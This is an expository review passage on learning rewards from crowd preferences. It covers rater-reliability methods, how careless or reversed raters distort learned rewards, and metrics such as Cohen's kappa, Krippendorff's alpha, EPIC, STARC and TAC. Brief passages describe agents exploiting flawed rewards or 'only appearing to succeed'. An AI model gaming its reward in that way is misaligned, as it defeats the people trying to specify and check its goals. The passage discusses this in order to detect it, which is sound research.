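Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, estimate raters' accuracy with a spectral method and use the combined answers to train simulated robots. The method records how much each pair of raters agrees in a table, the covariance matrix. It then gives each rater a weight, chosen so that the product of any two raters' weights is close to their entry in the table. The list of weights is the matrix's leading eigenvector, v. For Ada, Ben and Cleo, the weights should be roughly in the proportions 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2.

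If f_i is +1 when rater i prefers the left clip and −1 otherwise, the crowd's answer is

$$\hat y=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i \hat v_i f_i\Big)$$

When Ada picks the left clip and the other two pick the right, the sum is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. It is positive, so Ada's choice wins again.

Chhan and colleagues used only simulated crowds. They created 300, each with 7, 11 or 15 raters, mostly with error rates between 15% and 40%, close to the range that an earlier study had found in people. The spectral method had a lower error rate than majority voting in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. Its advantage was greatest in crowds with both very good and very bad raters. The combined answers were also nearly always better than those of the best single rater.

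To test whether a few points of accuracy matter, the researchers trained three kinds of simulated robot on answers from two 15-member crowds. They picked one crowd in which the spectral method was about four points more accurate than voting, and another in which the two were about equal. With the first crowd, robots trained on the spectral answers earned more of the true reward than those trained on the voted answers in all three tasks, and in two they came close to robots trained on perfect answers. With the second crowd, the difference was small. Four points may have made a visible difference because labelling errors early in training can affect everything the robot tries afterwards.

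Simulated raters do not take a common shortcut or consult the same chatbot, so the study did not test the method on the errors that are hardest for it to handle. The study also required every rater to answer every question, so a 15-member crowd costs 15 times as much per comparison as the single answers that Stiennon and colleagues bought for most of their summaries.

### Learning the reward and the raters together

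Other methods need only one answer per question, because they judge raters against the reward model instead of against each other. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add a competence β for each rater s to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A\succ B\mid s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_s(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

If A's reward is one point higher than B's, a rater with competence β = 1 chooses A 73% of the time, as in the ordinary model. A rater with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with β = −1 chooses A only 27% of the time. The algorithm alternates between estimating the rewards given the raters' competence and estimating their competence given the rewards.

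On real answers, the gain was small. In one dataset, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgements about which of two photographs showed the older person, and Shejole and colleagues checked the results against the people's actual ages. Their method put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.01% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions, which left less for the method to correct. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%, but an older method reached 70.0%.

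Estimating raters' competence helped when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to the photograph data. Some spammers chose at random, some always picked the same side, and some gave the opposite of the right answer. As spammers rose to 44% of the workforce, the ordinary model's performance declined substantially, while that of methods that estimated competence declined much less. In simulations with few answers and no raters who reversed them, the simpler models did slightly better because there was too little data to estimate everyone's competence.

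*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that learn while raters are still answering. Its method, TriTrust, gives each rater a trust value that can be positive, near zero or negative. A negative value reverses the rater's answers, so the agent can learn even from someone who is consistently wrong.

The ambiguity in Ada's square root returns here with higher stakes. Reversing the sign of the whole reward and of every trust value leaves all the predicted answers unchanged, but an agent trained on the reversed reward will do the opposite of what the reliable raters want. Which version the algorithm finds depends on how training starts. The table shows how often it found the right one in 200 simulated runs:

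| Simulated raters | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts at large random values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

When the reward starts at zero and all raters have equal trust, the first update works much like a vote in which the larger group sets the direction. The algorithm then lowers the trust assigned to raters who disagree. If the reward instead starts at large random values, chance can set the direction before the ratings have any effect. In a further test with ten raters, starting at zero succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, and failed when there were more reversed raters. Random clickers had little effect because their answers favor no particular direction.

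### What bad answers do to the agent

Random answers shrink the differences in a learned reward but leave their order intact. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time, the implied reward gap is 1. If a fifth of the answers then come from people who click at random, A's share drops to 68% and the gap to 0.78. If those people instead answer in reverse, the share drops to 64% and the gap to 0.57. A stays ahead in both cases. This fits Wu's experiment with reversed choices, in which the gap between replies shrank long before the reward model's accuracy fell much. A smaller gap still matters because the penalty for drifting from the starting model is then larger relative to the reward, so the agent learns less from its raters.

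The damage can be far greater when the agent's behaviour determines which clips raters see next. Hosseini and colleagues trained simulated robots with four artificial raters, one of which tended to prefer the worse clip. In a task where a robot arm has to sweep an object into a hole, PEBBLE, which weights all raters equally, almost never succeeded. TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, and an agent trained directly on the true reward succeeded every time. One reversed rater can do this damage, even though three reliable raters should in theory outvote it, because an early mistake in the reward changes what the robot tries, and later comparisons then cover behaviour that may be of little use. When the fourth rater answered at random instead, every method learned something and the differences between methods were smaller.

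More data can make up for random answers. In a walking task with two reliable and three random raters, TriTrust's average score was only 263 after 500 comparisons but reached a high level after 3,000 to 5,000. When a rater who gave reversed answers replaced one of the random raters, the score after 500 comparisons was 533, because the algorithm could flip those answers back. Extra comparisons did not bring the same improvement when reversed raters dominated.

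It is unclear how many real raters are reversed, meaning that they consistently choose the worse answer. A rater could do this by misreading the question. Raters who prefer longer answers are not reversed, because they are right whenever the longer answer is better. Their bias affects only some questions, so a single trust value per rater is too coarse to describe it.

### A poor rater or a sincere minority?

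A rater who consistently wants something different from the majority also looks like a reversed rater. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 people judging a one-legged robot, 11 of whom wanted it to run forward and four to jump high. Early in training, when the robot could rarely do both, the spectral weights separated the two groups at about zero. A negative weight reverses a vote, so a minority member's preference for a higher jump would count as evidence against it. The reward would be closer to that person's wishes if they had not taken part.

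The researchers also show how a developer could avoid this. In a larger simulation with 110 people in the majority and 40 in the minority, they clustered the weights and found both groups without knowing who belonged to which. Combining the answers within each group then reproduced the majority's preferences perfectly and the minority's with an error rate of about 1%. Later in training, when the robot had learned to run and jump at the same time, the groups no longer disagreed about the clips and the clusters disappeared.

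Clusters of raters who agree with each other can help distinguish a minority with different goals from random clickers. Two people who share an aim and each express it correctly 90% of the time will agree on 82% of pairs, whereas two random clickers will agree on half. But people who use the same chatbot will also agree with each other, as will several accounts run by one fraudster. The paper that introduced the spectral method used the same pattern to detect a "cartel", a small group trying to steer the result. Chhan and colleagues use the same mathematics but treat the cartel as a minority with different goals.

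Xu and Malkin's survey contains a likely example of a false minority. Suspected chatbot users were more comfortable than other participants with drones filming them in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less inclined to support strict rules on data. Records of copying and pasting suggest that many of them were clicking without reading, but an algorithm given only their answers could classify them as a group with relaxed views on privacy.

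The opposite mistake is to treat disagreement as noise. Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has one underlying true preference, which they describe as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. Their method raised the share of MultiPref comparisons counted as ties from 12% to 29%, and they left the ties out of the training data. Some of these ties probably came from careless answers. Others may have been comparisons where people want different things, and the model learns nothing from those about how to treat either side.

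Evidence from outside the answers can help with both mistakes. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who failed a test for AI agents, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was not significantly different from the in-person average. They excluded people based on how they typed or responded to hidden instructions, not their opinions, so a person who sincerely approved of using AI could still be counted.

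## Measures of the quality of a reward specification

Researchers judge a finished reward by checking whether raters agree, comparing the reward with one they know to be right or with a person's ranking of behaviours, or training an agent on it. A reward can pass any one of these tests and still be badly wrong. Typing records and hidden instructions can expose a dishonest rater, but they do not measure the quality of the reward.

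### Agreement beyond chance

A raw percentage of agreement can mislead because raters sometimes agree by luck. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) describes a task in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Two raters who label items at random in those proportions will agree on 90.5% of them, so an agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

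Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{A_o-A_e}{1-A_e}$$

A_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and A_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement that would result from dealing out the same labels at random. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a small example in which Meg and Owen label ten items 0 or 1. This table counts the items that received each combination of labels:

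| | Owen chose 0 | Owen chose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Meg chose 0 | 5 items | 3 items |
| Meg chose 1 | 1 item | 1 item |

Meg and Owen agree on six of the ten items, so A_o is 0.6. Meg uses the label 1 for 20% of items and Owen for 40%. By chance, both would choose 1 on 8% of items and both would choose 0 on 48%, so A_e is 0.56 and kappa is 0.04/0.44, or 0.09. For alpha, the 20 labels are pooled, giving 14 zeros and 6 ones. Two labels drawn from this pool differ 44.2% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095, which, like kappa, is barely above the 0 expected by chance.

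Alpha suits crowd data better because it works with any number of raters, with missing answers and with graded scales. On a scale from 1 to 5, it can weight each disagreement by the square of the gap, so 1 against 5 counts 16 times as much as 1 against 2. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four people each rate up to 12 items. Alpha is 0.74 if all disagreements count equally and 0.85 with squared weights, so a published alpha is hard to interpret without its weighting. Items with a single rating don't count toward alpha, so in Stiennon and colleagues' data it could cover only the minority of summary pairs that more than one rater had judged.

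Raters can agree often because they share the same error. Suppose that two raters compare pairs of answers, and that the longer answer is better in exactly half of the pairs. If each rater independently picks the longer answer 95% of the time regardless of quality, they agree on 90.5% of pairs. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa is 0.81, yet each rater picks the better answer only half the time. Two careful raters who independently recognise the better answer 80% of the time agree on 68% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.36. A developer who selected raters by kappa would therefore choose the less accurate pair. Artstein and Poesio similarly warn that two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

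### Distance from a known reward

In an experiment with a known true reward, a researcher can compare the crowd's reward with it directly. Subtracting one table of numbers from the other does not work, as a dog that can be either in a garden or on a path shows. Its owner wants it to stay on the path:

| Step | Intended reward | Shaped version | Reward for entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden to garden | 0 | 0 | 0 |
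| Garden to path | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Path to garden | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Path to path | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The shaped version adds a potential of 10 for being on the path, with a discount factor of 0.9. It differs from the intended reward by up to 10 points, but the dog still does best by staying on the path. The reward for entering differs from the intended reward by only one point in one entry, yet the dog then does best by stepping in and out of the garden forever. Multiplying every entry by 100 would also change the numbers without changing the best policy. A useful distance between reward functions should therefore ignore shaping and scale.

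Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose such a distance, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The calculation first removes any shaping by converting each reward R into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here s is the old state, a is the action and s′ is the new state. S and S′ are states drawn at random, and A is an action drawn at random. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving the new state, and subtracts a constant and the average reward for leaving the old state.

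In the shaped version, steps that start on the path have an average reward of −5, and the overall average is 0, so the converted reward for a step from path to path is 0 + 0.9 × (−5) + 5 − 0 = 0.5. The intended reward gives 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45, which is also 0.5. After this conversion, the two columns match in every row, with values of −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The reward for entering becomes −0.275, 0.275, 0.225 and −0.225.

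The researcher then decides how much weight to give each transition, meaning each possible step from one state to another. This choice is the coverage distribution. The last step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the converted rewards over those transitions and turn it into a distance between 0 and 1:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

If all four steps have equal weight, the shaped version is at distance 0 from the intended reward. The reward for entering has a correlation of 0.10 with the intended reward and is at distance 0.67 from it.

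Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change its correlation with another reward, which is why *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes EPIC as invariant to scale and shift as well as shaping. Ignoring constants is safe in the endless tasks that Gleave and colleagues assume. In a task that can end, adding a bonus for every move may keep a delivery van from ever arriving. A researcher has to include transitions after the end, with zero reward, or EPIC will treat the rewards with and without the bonus as identical.

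### Small distances and bad policies

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where the agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal. They used synthetic data to learn several rewards, measured each one's distance from the true reward on transitions from random exploration, and trained new agents on it:

| Reward | EPIC distance | True return of an agent trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 |
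| Learned from numerical labels | 0.04 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, version 1 | 0.57 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, version 2 | 0.78 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance predicted a good agent. Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make the measure fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot, so Mirage had a smaller distance than any learned reward, yet it produced one of the worst agents. When the researchers mixed random exploration with expert runs, which often get round the wall, Mirage's distance rose to 0.40. A crowd's reward could have a similar fault if it gives a high value to something that no rater saw.

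EPIC comes with a guarantee, but a loose one. Gleave and colleagues prove that the return lost by following the learned reward's best policy is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2\,D_{\text{EPIC}}}{1-\gamma}$$

where ‖R‖₂ is the size of the true reward, and K measures how badly the coverage distribution under-represents the transitions that the agents make. Suppose that every reward is 1 or −1. The loss can never exceed 2/(1 − γ), so the bound adds information only for distances below 1/8, even with perfect coverage (K = 1). In a world with nine states and four actions, giving every transition equal weight can require a K as high as 324. The threshold then falls to 0.0004.

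In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object that this bound compares the loss with the size of the numbers in the reward, when it should compare it with how much the agent could gain or lose. For example, two rewards could both give 1,000 points for walking through a wall but disagree about everything the agent can do. The impossible step would dominate the correlation, so the distance between the rewards would be close to 0.

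The STARC family of distances between reward functions takes into account where each action leads. A small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case loss relative to the range of returns the agent could achieve, and a large one means some policies would produce a large loss. On 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small simulated worlds, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

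In larger tasks, researchers have to estimate these distances from samples, and noise can inflate them. In a simulated reaching task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the real distance is 0. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the four tested rewards in a sensible order, but a single estimate would have been hard to interpret on its own.

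*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) points out that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate.

A crowd-made reward is hard to evaluate mainly because there is usually no true reward to compare it with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained with different methods or data and trusting a large group of similar ones more. This works only if the models make different mistakes, and models trained on the same raters' answers could all have learned the same preference for longer responses.

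### Comparison with a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace the true reward with a person's ranking of some behaviours. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures how well the ranking matches the order of the returns:

$$\text{TAC}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The score runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Shaping and positive rescaling do not change the score if the task never ends and the compared behaviours start in the same situation.

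Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with a car and four behaviours, one of which has an uncertain outcome:

| Behaviour | Return | Order by return | Person's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% chance of driving safely, 10% chance of crashing | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The four behaviours form six pairs. The reward function's ranking matches the person's on five of them and differs on whether parking is better than a 10% risk of a crash. There are no ties, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

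Doubling the crash penalty to 100 lowers the return of the risky drive to −1, which puts it below parking and raises TAC to 1. The new reward would still favour driving with a 5% risk of a crash, because 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 is 4.5. The person might find that just as unacceptable, but TAC does not reflect this because it measures agreement only on the behaviours in the ranking.

Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking behaviours that are as varied as possible. In the Hungry Thirsty task, scores based on 12 runs correlated highly with scores based on 1,200, so a person may not have to rank many runs.

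### What the score did for specialists

The same paper tested TAC on 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. They chose between pairs of rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task, many of them taken from Booth and colleagues' data, and tried to match an expert's ranking of 12 runs. Everyone worked under three conditions, with the rewards alone, with each reward's TAC score as well, and with the score plus a chart comparing the rankings:

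| | Rewards only | With score | With score and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better reward | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time | 11.0 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 6.6 minutes |

The better reward was the one that produced better-performing agents. The differences in success and workload were statistically significant, but those in time were not. When they saw only the rewards, more than half of the participants did no better than guessing, although three made no mistakes.

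The "expert" ranking came from the true task metric, the same metric that determined which reward was better. The study therefore shows that the score helps people when the ranking is right, but not that people can produce a correct ranking. The times also exclude the work of producing the ranking.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave a harder task to eleven practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates, who tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of clips, and participants reviewed 15 of those pairs. After each change, five participants saw the return of every clip, and the other six also saw the TAC score.

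Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with TAC and 20% of the time in the control group. Workload was about 30% lower with TAC. The difference in landings was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The control group's average of 0.20 had a standard error of 0.20, which implies that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards hardly ever did. Agents trained on the game's standard reward landed every time, so even the rewards from the TAC group were well short of a good one.

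### Learning a reward from the score

The score saved participants little of the tuning itself. They adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore turned TAC into Soft-TAC, an objective that an algorithm can maximise directly. For each comparison, it adds

$$y\,\tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1-G_2)\big)$$

where y is 1 if the person preferred clip 1 and −1 if they preferred clip 2, G₁ and G₂ are the predicted returns, and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. The flat ends distinguish Soft-TAC from ordinary Bradley–Terry training. If the model's prediction is wrong by a gap of 5 points, the answer pulls on that gap with a force of 0.99 in Bradley–Terry training but only 0.0002 in Soft-TAC with α = 1. A few careless answers can then do little damage. The same flattening would silence correct answers from a few raters who had noticed a mistake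 that everyone else missed.

In Lunar Lander, agents trained on rewards learned with Soft-TAC landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for Bradley–Terry, but the difference was not significant. In Hopper, where the answers came from several annotators, the two methods produced similar returns of 1,011 and 991, while an agent trained on the true reward reached 2,540.

The clearest gain was in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where average lap times were 271 seconds with Soft-TAC and 278 with Bradley–Terry training. The researchers labelled those comparisons by lap time, so this result provides little evidence about human raters.

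Muslimani and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised version of Soft-TAC, wrong answers do not change the best reward as long as the chance of a wrong answer is below 50% for every pair. Random errors meet this condition, but it fails when a shortcut misleads most raters about the same pair.

TAC and Soft-TAC both depend on a correct ranking. If raters judge the risky car from a single recording, nine times out of ten they will see a safe drive, so they may well rank it above the parked car. The original reward, with its crash penalty of 50, would then score a perfect 1, and training with Soft-TAC would produce a reward that favors the risky drive. Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge that the score can mislead designers when stated preferences differ from what the person really believes.

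### Which new tools have non-specialists tried?

No one appears to have tested the 2026 reward-design tools on non-specialists. Everyone who tuned Lunar Lander with TAC was a practitioner. Shi and Knox have not reported a user study. One step of their procedure requires a diagram of which quantities cause which, and it is unclear whether a newcomer could draw one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare imagined outcomes that differ in at most two features, because they expect such pairs to be easier to choose between. No people took part, so that expectation is untested. They used TAC to score their learned rewards on 500 runs from agents being trained on the true reward. These runs may include few of the tricks that an agent would discover while maximising a flawed reward, so the scores could be too favourable.

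The better evidence about non-specialists comes from two 2025 studies. Rani and colleagues tested tables of points, and Blair and colleagues tested reflective conversations. Neither study used TAC.

### Training an agent and watching it

The most common check is to train an agent on the reward and see what it does. Value iteration can compute the best policy exactly in a small task, but a learning algorithm may fail to find it in a larger one, which would make a good reward look bad.

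A flawed reward can also produce good behavior during testing. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but puts C above B. The agent goes to A whenever it can, so the reward seems right. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. They also compare two rewards for a small grid that lead to the same best route when every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, one of the rewards makes it worth taking a 1-point penalty to walk farther from a cliff, where falling carries a 4-point penalty. Testing the agent only where it never slips would not reveal this difference.

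Success with one algorithm is also weak evidence that a reward is well specified. In the maze experiment, the method that learned a reward from demonstrations trained an agent alongside it. The agents from the method's two versions scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. New agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7, a failure that testing only the original agents would have missed.

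Varied test environments can expose disagreements that one environment hides. These examples suggest blocking the best option, making moves unreliable, or moving the goal farther away, as in the harder layouts where the Hungry Thirsty rewards failed. The developer should train a new agent in each environment, because a reward can carry over to a new environment even when the old policy does not. When Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in their maze, agents using the old policies ran straight into it, but new agents trained on the two best learned rewards did well.

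A large set of test cases can still lack relevant variation. The Gran Turismo agents drove 552 cars with rewards learned from recordings of 19, but all on the same track. Someone also has to judge what the agents do, and judges who watch through the same camera as the original raters will also mistake a hand hovering in front of an object for one grasping it.

### An order of checks without a true metric

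No study has tested a complete sequence of checks for a crowd-made reward when there is no true task metric. The following order is an inference from the results above. It starts with the checks that need the fewest resources and puts agent training after the answers have passed them.

1. Repeat a few questions to the same raters, give some questions to several raters, and calculate alpha. If the answers are close to chance, fix the instructions or the recruitment before collecting more.
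2. Investigate a small random sample of answers with evidence the raters did not have, for example by running the program, reading the whole passage or waiting for the outcome. Count how often raters made the same mistake. This should happen even if alpha is high.
3. Ask people who did not supply the reward to rank a dozen or more complete behaviours, with full information about what happened in each. Include likely exploits, such as doing nothing, going round in a loop or only appearing to succeed. Calculate TAC, and look at every pair on which the reward and the ranking disagree.
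4. Train new agents with more than one algorithm in several environments, and examine the behaviours that earn the most reward. If any are bad, add them to the ranking, collect new comparisons that include them, and repeat the last two steps.

Training comes last because it requires the most resources, but it should still be included, since it is the only one of these checks that can reveal an exploit nobody thought of. Without a true reward, EPIC cannot replace any of the four checks, but it can measure how much a reward changed after a new batch of answers.

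| Measure | What it needs | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa or alpha | Several raters for the same items | Careless answers, unclear instructions, different standards | Mistakes that raters share |
| EPIC | A true reward and a broad set of transitions | Differences that go beyond scale and shaping | Faults in rarely sampled transitions; differences that impossible steps drown out |
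| STARC | A true reward and samples of where actions lead | Differences that affect policies in that environment | Problems in other environments; small differences hidden by noise |
| TAC | A trustworthy ranking of behaviours | Rewards that put those behaviours in the wrong order | Behaviours outside the ranking; errors in the ranking |
| One trained agent | A learning algorithm and someone to judge the result | Exploits that this agent finds | Faults that appear with other algorithms or layouts |
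| Several agents in varied environments | More computing and more judging | Rewards that work only in one setting | Situations nobody included; faults the judges cannot see |
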